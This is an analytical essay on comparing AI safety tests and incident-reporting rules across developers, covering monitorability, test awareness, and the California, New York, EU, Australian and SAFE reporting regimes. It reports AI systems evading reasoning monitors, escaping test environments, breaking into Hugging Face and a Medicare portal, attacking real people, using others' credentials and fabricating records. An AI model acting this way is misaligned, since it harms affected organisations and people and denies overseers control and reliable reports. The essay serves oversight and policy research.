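Microsoft has already tried OpenAI's measurement on its own model, MAI-2 Base. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes Suleyman as saying that the two numbers are directly comparable because both companies use the same tokenizer. Suleyman expects that comparisons with other laboratories might need bits per byte and different test texts.

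A change of tokenizer can also distort one company's record. OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published graph may not correct for this. If the new tokens held 5% more text, a model that predicts as well as GPT-4 would score about 0.96 instead of 0.91, and the graph would understate the progress of later models.

Tokenizers also affect tests that don't measure perplexity. If models A and B may each write 32,000 tokens, A can produce about 128,000 bytes of text and B only about 96,000. Models can also do different amounts of computation for the same number of tokens, because some use all their weights for every token and others use only a small part. A model that uses 13 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token does roughly a quarter as much calculation as a model that uses all of its 52 billion. Testers can give two such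 models equal amounts of text, computation or money, but usually not all three at once. If the test is meant to represent an attacker who pays for access, a limit on cost is probably the most realistic.

### What bits per byte leave out

The correction removes only the effect of token length. Testers must still use the same text and give each model the same amount of preceding text, because models usually predict better with more context. The choice of text also favours some models. A model trained on little code would do badly on OpenAI's sample, so it could stay within a limit based on that sample while becoming very capable in biology. If the sample were shared widely, a developer could train on it and lower its model's score through memorisation.

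Pachocki acknowledges the difficulty with datasets and lists three other weaknesses, which Mint's *Explained* quotes. Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about. It also misses advances made after pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. In particular, chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, makes models far more capable without reducing their perplexity. On OpenAI's own graph, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, though they came out almost three years apart. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models. A limit on perplexity alone would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

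The last weakness is that nobody knows the lowest possible score, which is above zero because part of any text is unpredictable, however good the model. If the floor for OpenAI's sample were 0.60, a fall from 0.80 to 0.76 would remove a fifth of the avoidable error. So would a fall from 0.70 to 0.68, which is only half as large. People negotiating a limit close to the floor would therefore be arguing about small differences in score that could reflect large changes in ability.

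Outsiders cannot check most of these figures, because they would need the base model, before it was trained to be an assistant, and the probability it gave to each token. Both are available for many open-weight models, but the developer of a closed model has to report the number itself or let an auditor measure it. Mowshowitz still wants every developer to publish its scores, arguing that changes within one family of models are informative even if different families cannot yet be compared. This seems right, since a sudden drop from a company's own previous score does not depend on anyone else's tokenizer. Developers could agree to treat such a drop as a trigger for closer testing, although it could not show that one company's model is safer than another's.

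### Reading a model's reasoning

In many safety tests, a grader reads the model's written reasoning for signs that the model meant to break a rule or knew it was breaking one. The UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. If two models differ in monitorability, the same grader with the same instructions will catch more of what the more monitorable model does.

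Suppose model X breaks a rule in 10% of runs, and the grader catches 80% of these cases. Model Y breaks it in 20% of runs but writes less about what it is doing, and the grader catches only 30%. If there are no false alarms, the recorded rates are 8% for X and 6% for Y, so Y looks safer even though it breaks the rule twice as often. Testers could correct for this by dividing each recorded rate by the grader's detection rate for that model (8% ÷ 0.8 = 10% and 6% ÷ 0.3 = 20%). To find the detection rates, they would have to try the grader on cases where they already know what the model did, and these may be easier to spot than the cases that matter.

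Some differences in written reasoning come from product design. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares what the companies promised customers in their documentation as of May. OpenAI supplied summaries of its models' reasoning and a count of the tokens used, but not the reasoning itself. Anthropic could return the full text or a summary, though its Fable and Mythos models left the reasoning out by default. Google displayed the reasoning in one of its consoles. An outside evaluator who gave a grader whatever each company supplied would be comparing a transcript with a summary. Developers could remove this difference by giving evaluators the original text under a confidentiality agreement.

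Full access would not make the texts equally informative. In the AI Security Institute's cheating tests, some models wrote hardly any reasoning for the step in question, because each model controls how much it writes. Models can also solve increasingly hard problems without writing out their working. The institute tested this with mathematical problems. According to the Chinese news site Phoenix, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way would take a strong student an estimated six minutes or so, while GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take about 40. A grader who reads everything GPT-6 Astra writes may therefore still miss much of what went into its answer.

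OpenAI studied where this ability comes from in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), which found that models with lower perplexity before later training reason better without written steps, and that some architectural changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over what its reasoning contains. The study treats both abilities as imperfect proxies for monitorability, but together they still suggest that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. Pachocki's proposed limit on perplexity would therefore also slow the loss of one of the main ways of checking a model's behaviour. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*,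 one milestone he suggests for passing the limit is a successor to the monitors that read reasoning.

Looped models clearly differ from other models in their architecture. They send their intermediate results through the same layers several times before producing a token, so they can do more calculation without writing more. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) varied the number of loops in two such models on eight tasks. Monitorability changed with the number of loops, and neither the models' success rate nor the length of their reasoning explained the changes. On most tasks the models wrote about the same amount however many loops they used. An evaluator who used the length of a looped model's reasoning to judge how much of its work was visible would be misled.

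When a test uses a model's reasoning, developers could report how far a grader can rely on that reasoning as well as the test result. The Frontier Model Forum has recommended standards for measuring this. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) sets out five conditions that must all hold for monitoring to work, with one indicator for each. If several indicators fail together, the earliest broken condition is where the problem began. Developers could share this reporting format and still keep their own monitors. They would need to update the reports often, because many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the British institute had expected, according to the technical report on its tests, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

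### Models that suspect a test

A model may also behave differently because it has noticed the test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares six models' behaviour in a safety evaluation with their behaviour in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the evaluation, which is the opposite of the common fear that models behave better when they think somebody is watching.

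The evaluation examined whether agents respect warnings that they come across during long tasks. The real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The news site Infobae, in *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), gives the rates:

| | In the evaluation | In real use |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the model wrote that it was in a test, across the six models | 57.0% to 83.7% | 4.6% to 23.5% |
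| Success when the model guessed the right purpose of the test | 61.3% | – |
| Success when it guessed the opposite purpose | 22.8% | – |
| Success overall | 46.1% | – |

Success rates in the evaluation were between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points lower than in real use. One explanation is that models mistook the evaluation for a test with the opposite purpose, resisting malicious instructions. A model that made this mistake would take the warning for an attacker's trick, ignore it, and fail. An experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers told models only that they were in an evaluation, performance did not change significantly. Naming the correct purpose raised performance substantially, and naming the wrong one lowered it.

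These findings are a serious problem for giving every model the same test, because models may guess its purpose differently. Suppose two hypothetical models both succeed at the rates in the table, 61.3% after a right guess and 22.8% after an opposite one. If one guesses right 80% of the time and the other 20%, and all their other guesses are the opposite, they will score about 54% and 31%. The whole 23-point gap comes from their guesses about the test, not from how much they heed warnings. Among the six models, the gap between evaluation and real use was largest for those that most often named a wrong purpose, so applying the same correction to every model would not work.

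Models that did better in the evaluation also tended to do better in real use, and OpenAI concludes that the test still helps to compare models. The ranking may thus be roughly right even when the rates are badly wrong. But the evidence is thin because there were only six models, the test cases matched the real cases only approximately, and all of the real cases came from one company's product. It is unknown whether the ranking would hold in a comparison between developers, whose models may have learned to expect different kinds of test.

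Leaving out every run in which a model mentions a test would not solve the problem. It would discard 57% of the runs for one model and 84% for another, and the remaining runs may be unusual in other ways. A model that writes little reasoning would also seem less suspicious of being tested than it is. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) advises evaluators to count undesired behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. It studied a case in which Anthropic's Mythos 5, during a test at the British institute, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In simulated repeats, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that such people were part of the simulation. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.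 Other companies' models gave similar results.

More realistic tests would help for a time. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details, and has different models continue from the same point, while another language model simulates the tools' responses. The models can sometimes detect inconsistencies in those responses. A new generation of models may recognize an environment as artificial when the previous generation did not, so a common test will stop being useful sooner for some models than for others. If one developer's newest model recognizes a test and another developer's older model does not, their results will not be comparable, even under identical conditions. Developers can reduce this risk by regularly checking test results against what each model does in real use. Doing this across companies would require them to classify real cases in the same way and trust each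 other's records.

### Giving every model the same practice

Models also differ in how much they were trained for a particular test. A model trained on many questions in the style of a benchmark will score higher than an equally able model that was not. To correct for this, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025), took 24 benchmarks and gave 61 models the same extra training on each benchmark's own practice data before testing them. They then looked at how far the benchmarks agreed on the order of the models.

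The rankings agreed much more closely once every model had the same practice, so much of the original disagreement was due to unequal preparation rather than lasting differences between the models. The study also found that perplexity predicted scores much better after this training, which somewhat supports Pachocki's view that perplexity tracks a model's underlying ability.

Training every model on the same practice examples before testing could work for dangerous capabilities, where testers want to see a model's best performance. The results would depend less on how skilfully each laboratory wrote its prompts. But the training would be expensive for long agent tasks, and far fewer practice examples exist for attacking a network than for answering science questions. Testers would also be training models to do dangerous things, and would have to keep the resulting versions secure. Practice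 on harmless tasks with the same tools and format might provide part of the benefit at much lower risk. Closed models would be harder to test this way, because their developers would have to do the training themselves or let somebody else do it.

The method would defeat the purpose of behaviour tests. If every model practised respecting warnings before a test of whether it respects warnings, the test would measure how well the model learns and show little about what it does in ordinary use. For tests of safeguards, the method's usefulness depends on who can retrain the model. Extra training can weaken a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Testers ought to examine this risk in open-weight models, where it is realistic because anyone who downloads the weights can do the same. For a closed model that customers cannot retrain, the result would describe a version they cannot use.

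Better agreement between tests also does not by itself show that they measure safety. Scores on many safety benchmarks already rise and fall largely with general capability. Common training could make several of these benchmarks rank models the same way just because they all measured general capability more cleanly. Even a stable ranking does not show whether the top models have crossed a threshold.

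### Which comparisons hold

Where no correction is possible, a developer can still make a safety case, a written argument with evidence that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators can judge each case on its merits, much as they do for nuclear reactors of different designs. The evidence need not come from identical tests. OpenAI gives auditing agents large amounts of computing power to search for ways a model might misbehave, and lets them change the tasks as they learn more about the model. The audits have found models that used other people's credentials and models that fabricated missing records. Because each audit proceeds differently, we cannot compare the number of failures found in one model with the number found in another. OpenAI turns some of the findings into fixed tests, which it can run on other models.

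The table sorts the main comparisons on the assumption that all laboratories use the same test set-up.

| What people want to compare | How far they can compare it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks with checkable answers, for models that accept the same inputs | Directly | Agreement on whether the budget limits text, computation or cost |
| Perplexity of base models with the same tokenizer | Directly | The same unseen text and the same amount of preceding context |
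| Prediction by base models with different tokenizers | After correction | Bits per byte on the same unseen text |
| Dangerous capabilities of unequally prepared models | After correction | The same practice before the test, and permission to train each model |
| Misbehaviour that a grader finds by reading reasoning | After correction | The original reasoning, and a measured detection rate for each model |
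| Behaviour in tests that models recognise | Roughly, after correction | A check against each model's behaviour in real use |
| Products with different safeguards, tools or teams of agents | Separate safety argument | Evidence about the complete product in its intended use |
| Risks from open-weight and closed models | Separate safety argument | For open weights, tests after hostile retraining; for closed weights, evidence that safeguards and security hold |
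| Oversight of models that do much of their reasoning unwritten | Separate safety argument | Evidence from actions and from monitors that do not depend on written reasoning |

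## How do incident-reporting procedures differ?

Incident-reporting rules differ in which events count, how soon the developer must report them and who receives the report. Developers who disagree about a test score can rerun the test, but they can't rerun an incident, so later readers depend on what somebody recorded at the time. That record depends largely on what the rules required.

### What the laws count as an incident

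The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: death or bodily injury from interference with a model's weights, death or bodily injury from loss of control of a model, and harm resulting from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

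The law also covers one case in which nobody has come to harm. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Other near misses fall outside the law. For example, a developer would not have to report an agent that left its test environment through an accidental gap, if the agent deceived no one, hurt no one and did little damage.

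The developer must report an incident to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four definitions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). An earlier version set its own threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026).

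New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they determine that it has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe it has. California gives them 15 days from when they "discover" the incident, but the law does not define that word, so the clock may start later than New York's. Suppose a developer learns enough on 1 March to reasonably believe an incident has occurred and confirms it on 20 March. New York's deadline is 4 March. California's is 16 March if reasonable belief counts as discovery, or 4 April if only confirmation does.

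The two states have therefore harmonised which incidents they count, but not their reporting deadlines. This is probably better than the reverse, because a company can meet both deadlines by keeping to the shorter one, whereas nobody could combine the two states' figures if they counted different things.

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as a malfunction or other event that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Sidhu and colleagues point out that this definition leaves out near misses. For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, the Act allows two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents.

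The Act separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The July 2025 code of practice, which developers can sign as a way to show they comply, sets fixed deadlines for these reports. The deadlines match those for high-risk systems, except that the code adds a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches.

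Australia has a proposal but no draft law. On 10 November 2026 its government announced six duties for frontier AI companies, including one to notify the government of incidents "rapidly". Piper Alderman notes that the announcement defines neither a notifiable incident nor "rapidly". In recommendations published the same day, a government review asked ministers to consider time-bound reporting of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents caused by agents. If they follow it, Australia's definition will be much wider than California's, because it will depend on what the model did rather than how many people it hurt.

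A wider definition has support elsewhere. In Britain, a parliamentary committee has listed the lack of mandatory reporting for incidents and near misses as one of ten critical weaknesses, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Some researchers want developers to report every incident, however small, because harms that look trivial one at a time can be severe in total. This would mean more work for developers and for the authorities that read the reports. But under California's definition, which requires deaths or a billion dollars in damage, years could pass before there are enough reports to learn from. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53 and the similar frameworks it inspired in New York and Illinois, says California still needs to ensure that the government receives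 enough information about serious incidents.

### A voluntary exchange with stricter terms

Members of the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) would report more than any of these laws requires. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, opened a draft of SAFE for comment on 4 August 2026. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would report any case in which an AI system enters or exploits someone else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects it has no permission. They would also report certain near misses. None of these triggers requires injury or a minimum amount of damage.

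Members would notify affected organisations as soon as possible and send a first confidential report to the exchange within four business days. Where appropriate, they would publish a preliminary account within 30 days, and they would report on their repairs within 90. They would also have to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data within 72 hours, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The exchange would look for failures that recur across companies and recommend controls against them. The Linux Foundation says it could also publish tests and detection rules for other organisations to reuse. Government agencies could take part only as observers, without control.

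The draft's weakness was that the alliance did not include OpenAI or Anthropic when it published the proposal. Both companies' models had just broken out of tests and into other companies' systems. A voluntary exchange can set strict terms partly because the companies with the most to report can choose not to join.

| Rule | Near misses | Deadline for the first report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
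| California's SB 53 | Only deception of the developer that shows increased catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority for the 24-hour notice |
| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | An office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority for the 24-hour notice |
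| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | National authorities |
| EU AI Act and code, general-purpose models | No | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the code | AI Office |
| Australia's proposal | Undecided | "Rapidly" | Australian government |
| SAFE draft | Some | Four business days | The exchange, and separately the affected organisations |

### Who sees a report, and what it can cost the sender

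California and New York both exempt incident reports from public-records requests but let officials share them with other government bodies. In California, the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services may send a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. New York's office may, but need not, consider the same risks when sharing reports.

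The public will see only yearly summaries with names removed, from January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York. Removing names may not hide which company was involved. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) counted only two publicly known developers covered by the law in January 2026, OpenAI and xAI. If only those two could have caused an incident, readers have an even chance of guessing which one did before they read the details. Officials may respond by making the summaries vaguer, and other developers would then learn less from them.

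The EU's AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they receive. SAFE's first reports would also be confidential, but its preliminary accounts would normally become public within a month, far sooner than anything under the American laws.

Companies that report incidents have little legal protection. Neither American law prevents the state from using a report against the company that sent it. A large developer that fails to report can be fined up to $1 million in California, and in New York up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Axios also found no formal safe harbour in SAFE that would legally protect members who disclose something damaging. The alliance is relying on security teams' existing habit of sharing threat information.

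Australia may go further. A parliamentary committee's final report recommends extending "limited-use" protection to what AI companies must tell certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity. As Piper Alderman explains, regulators could not use that information to impose penalties, though they could investigate independently and penalise the company for what they found. The government has agreed to explore such protection but did not mention it when it announced the new duties. It is also considering a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. If the limited-use rule covered fines but not criminal charges, a company's lawyers might well advise it to report as little as the law allowed.

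At least in California, employees get more help with reporting than their employers do. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. New York's reporting section has no equivalent. The EU's general whistleblower directive covers people who report breaches of the AI Act.

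Both American laws allow mutual recognition. Each state's office may designate a federal law or guidance document whose reporting requirements are substantially equivalent or stricter, and a developer can then comply with the state law by following the federal one. Bills are before Congress, but neither state needs to wait for a statute because guidance would be enough. California would accept federal compliance even if the developer sent the state nothing. New York would require a copy of each report when the developer files it federally, which would keep the state's own count complete.

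### The Hugging Face break-in under each rule

Suppose OpenAI discovered its test agents' break-in at Hugging Face on Monday 6 July 2026, that nobody was hurt, and that the damage was far below $1 billion. The date is invented to make the deadlines easy to compare.

| Rule | Would OpenAI have had to report? | Latest date and recipient |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed increased catastrophic risk | 21 July, Office of Emergency Services |
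| RAISE Act | No, because it was not in force; afterwards, the same test as in California | 9 July, had it applied, to the office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU code of practice | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach, if the duty covers internal testing | 11 July, AI Office |
| Australia's proposal | Impossible to say without a definition | "Rapidly", Australian government |
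| SAFE draft | Yes, had it been in force and OpenAI a member | Hugging Face as soon as possible; 10 July, the exchange |

The result under California's SB 53 is surprising because the event closely resembles the conduct the law describes. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, which are two of the law's three routes to catastrophe, but the harm was not large enough to qualify. The remaining ground for reporting is deception. The law excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, but this evaluation tested hacking ability, so the exclusion probably would not help OpenAI. OpenAI itself would still have to decide whether slipping through a gap in the test environment was a "deceptive technique" or merely an escape.

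California officials might have learned of the event by a slower route. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Hugging Face could also have reported the break-in, since the office must accept reports from the public. But the office must review only developers' reports and can choose whether to review the others.

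The EU's Act and code define incidents differently. A break-in meets the Act's definition only if it causes certain harms, such as serious damage to property or the exposure of personal data in breach of people's rights. It fits better under the code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches, and OpenAI has signed the code. However, the Act does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market. A developer could argue that this exclusion covers an internal evaluation, while a regulator could reply that the agents were no longer in a test once they entered another company's computers.

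SAFE's draft would have made it easiest to decide whether OpenAI had to report. The draft states, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", and adds that a belief that the environment was simulated does not remove the duty. This is a sensible rule for agents under test, which often assume that whatever they encounter is part of the exercise. It also leaves the developer less to interpret, because the only question is whether an agent entered a system without permission.

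SAFE was also the only one of the reporting rules aimed at warning Hugging Face. California's and New York's incident laws require developers to inform the state, but not the organisation whose computers the model entered. Other laws, such as those on data breaches, may require that, but an AI incident need not involve personal data. Hugging Face helped to draft SAFE, which may explain why the warning to affected organisations comes first.

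### When the developer finds out late

In the Australian case that prompted the new proposal, the delay began before any reporting deadline could have started. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reached non-public files. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reports that the incident also affected other federal and state data repositories. OpenAI has said that it learned of the breach only in August and that its review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records (CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*). In September it notified the government by emailing a generic address whose inbox staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026).

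Suppose the agent got in on 15 June and OpenAI found out on 10 August. The government would have heard by 13 August under New York's deadline, 59 days after the break-in, and by 25 August under California's, 71 days after it. In both cases, the first 56 days would have passed before OpenAI knew about the break-in. Harmonising the deadlines would save 12 days at most, so requiring regular searches of agents' logs for unauthorised access might do more good. California and New York require large developers to describe how they identify incidents but set no standard for how quickly they should find them.

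Automated searches would also miss some events. In an analysis by Yan and colleagues, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people reported 38.3% of production incidents in cloud services for generative AI, and automated monitors found the rest. Those incidents were mostly faults in running a service, so the share may be different for misbehaving agents. The finding is still a reason to let outsiders file reports, since a website's owner may notice an intruder before the developer does.

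The generic inbox is a smaller problem and easier to solve. New York will require each large developer to name three contact people whom officials can reach. In Australia, developers needed a known, monitored address for reaching officials. Before the announcement, OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that they could choose whether to notify anyone. The government plans to introduce its bill in 2027.

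### Why the databases' counts cannot be added

Public databases with no legal powers have collected AI incidents for years. Their editors wrote their own definitions and find cases in different ways.

| Database | What it admits | How it finds cases |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated | Submissions from the public, encouraged by a leaderboard, and news reports |
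| OECD's AI Incidents Monitor | Harm that has occurred, as the OECD defines it | Reports in reputable news media |
| AIAAIC Repository | Sudden events that become public and cause or could cause harm | Public information and submissions |

The independent project AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) defines its entries as events that have become public, so a confidential report to a regulator would not qualify. The word "alleged" broadens the AI Incident Database's definition by letting editors record a case before anyone has established what happened.

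Adding the totals from different incident databases would count some events twice and combine near misses with events that caused harm. Suppose one database lists 60 events, including 20 near misses, and another lists 50, all of which caused harm. If 30 events appear in both, the combined total is 110, but there are only 80 distinct events, of which 60 caused harm. Correcting the total would require matching the entries one by one, which is hard when an event is listed under the developer's name in one database and under the name of the company that used the model in the other.

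Even an accurate count of entries would be a poor measure of danger, because the number rises when journalists take more interest in AI or volunteers compete for a place on a leaderboard, and falls when companies settle privately. A sudden increase in one database is therefore weak evidence that AI has become more harmful, unless the database's sources and rules have stayed the same.

The databases also classify their cases differently. Some categories describe causes. The Goals, Methods and Failures scheme records what the system was for, what technology it used and what went wrong technically, and marks each label as "known" or "potential". Other categories describe harm. The AI Harm Framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm. A scheme from MIT sorts cases into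 seven domains and 24 subdomains. The AI Incident Database hosts several of these schemes, but its editors have not applied any of them to every entry, so a chart of incidents by category may cover only some of the cases.

Sidhu and colleagues argue that differences between classification schemes are less troublesome than differences between definitions. Two schemes designed for different questions can both be useful, and one database can hold both. Conflicting definitions create legal friction because a definition determines who must report. Developers planning a pool would therefore have to agree on which events to include, but they could leave the categories to later analysts if each entry described the event fully enough to be reclassified. Categories based on technology need redoing anyway, since a scheme from before today's language models would now put most incidents under "other".

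### One model, many deployments

A single flaw in a popular model can cause trouble in hundreds of products, and there is no agreed rule for whether to count this as one incident or hundreds. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the open problems. They also ask when a repeated failure becomes a new incident and how to count small harms that one model causes to many people.

The choice of what to count as an incident can reverse a comparison between developers. Suppose that a flaw in developer A's model affects 40 customer companies, while developer B's model has three unrelated flaws that each affect a different customer. Counted by cause, A has one incident and B has three. Counted by affected company, A has 40 and B has three. If A has 10,000 customers and B has 100, the share affected is 0.4% for A and 3% for B, so B looks worse again. A regulator looking for careless engineering might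 prefer to count causes, while an insurer who pays each victim would want to count affected companies.

How a developer counts incidents can also determine whether it must report at all. The damage threshold in SB 53 applies to "a single incident". Suppose a model attacks ten companies without human oversight and does $150 million of damage to each. The attacks cross the threshold if they count as one incident, with $1.5 billion of damage, but each falls well below it if they count as ten. The law does not define where one incident ends and another begins, so a developer that wanted to avoid reporting would have a reason to count each attack separately.

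Hugging Face was one of several organisations that OpenAI's models hacked. Mayger (2026), in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*, notes that the Medicare breach came to light in September, after a series of such incidents. A register could have one entry for each victim, one for each test that went wrong, or one for a weakness that several tests shared. Nobody outside OpenAI can count shared weaknesses without knowing whether the escapes had the same cause.

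If every entry in a pool separately recorded the model version, the product or test in which it ran, the suspected cause, the organisations affected and the number of people harmed, analysts could count incidents by any of these, and the pool would not have to choose one method. This information can be hard to get, because a developer may not know what happens inside a customer's product, and the customer may not know which model version it was using. Sidhu and colleagues compared published policies from 11 developers and found only two, Microsoft and Nvidia, that explicitly described a way to trace downstream effects back to their models. The comparison covers only published policies, so some of the other developers may do more in practice.

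### What investigators need from an agent's records

When a chatbot gives dangerous advice, the conversation usually contains most of the evidence. But an agent may take thousands of steps with several tools before anyone notices a problem, and the harmful step may make sense only to someone who has seen an earlier one. SAFE's draft would therefore have members preserve the prompts, the record of the agent's steps, its tool calls, and the identities, permissions and credentials it used. Justin Boitano of Nvidia compared the scaffold to an aircraft's flight recorder, because it handles everything the agent does.

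Action logs omit some of the information investigators need. Sidhu and colleagues describe a framework by Ezell and colleagues for investigating three kinds of causes: how the developer built and trained the system, what the agent encountered during the task (such as a malicious instruction hidden in a web page), and errors of understanding, such as misreading a request. Investigators also need the company's records of who changed the agent's permissions, which safeguards were supposed to be on, and who approved the test. Incidents involving several agents are harder to investigate because existing memory systems may not clearly record which agent knew what.

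A model's written reasoning can help investigators distinguish causes that look the same in the action log. Suppose the log shows that an agent used a stolen password to enter a company's server. If its reasoning shows that it thought the server was part of the exercise, the developer should isolate its tests better and make their boundaries clearer. If the reasoning shows that the agent knew the server was real and went ahead, the developer should still improve isolation but would also have to address the model's training. Investigators should not treat the written reasoning as a complete account, because models increasingly reason without writing it down.

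Reporting forms require much less than this. A California report must include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The European Commission's template starts with simple questions about what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves firm conclusions to a final report. The OECD and CSET frameworks call for more analysis at the outset. A short first report seems right when it is due within days. Sidhu and colleagues suggest giving each incident a number that links its first, follow-up and final reports, and having reporters mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown. Later reports could then replace early guesses in a database while staying linked to the same incident.

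Even small differences between forms can make comparisons misleading. The Commission's template has a field for when an incident ended but does not define the end. One company might give the date on which it fixed the system, and another the date on which the last victim recovered. If both had identical incidents, with the system fixed after three days and the last victim recovered after 60, the first company's incident would look 20 times shorter.

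Developers have several reasons to keep full logs to themselves. The logs can contain customers' files and conversations, and removing names does not fully protect customers, because researchers have shown that attackers can often recover sensitive details from anonymized data. After a break-in, the logs may include working passwords and a step-by-step method for repeating the attack. California's legislature similarly justified keeping reports secret on the grounds that they could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Models' original reasoning is also commercially sensitive, and several developers withhold it even from paying customers. Without a rule limiting how the log can be used, a company that hands over a complete one may also be giving a regulator or an opposing lawyer the best evidence against it.

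Some of these concerns are about who receives the log, and others are about whether it exists. A rule could therefore require developers to preserve complete records for a fixed period, send a short initial report, and open the records only to an investigator bound to secrecy. SB 53 already takes a similar approach to published safety documents, letting developers redact trade secrets and security details but requiring them to keep the original text for five years. It does not require them to keep incident logs, so a developer could file its short statement on time and delete the evidence that would explain the incident.

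## Can a common procedure end up suiting none of its users?

Several developers may negotiate a procedure that none of them would have chosen. It can still be worth adopting, because a developer who dislikes a rule can gain from the pool it makes possible. A simple numerical example shows when that gain is large enough to keep developers in the pool and when a compromise makes them leave.

### Three developers and one reporting rule

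Suppose three developers want a common rule for reporting incidents. The rule's breadth is the number of kinds of event it covers. Developer A prefers a breadth of 2, B prefers 4, and C, which also wants to learn from near misses, prefers 12. Each developer loses the square of the difference between the rule's breadth and the breadth it prefers, so large differences matter much more than small ones. The developers settle on the average, 6, which gives the smallest total loss. Each also gains 10 for every partner in the pool.

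| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred breadth | 2 | 4 | 12 | – |
| Cost of a common rule of 6 | 16 | 4 | 36 | 56 |
| Gain from two partners | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Net result with the common rule | 4 | 16 | −16 | 4 |
| Net result with own rule and translation | 12 | 12 | 12 | 36 |

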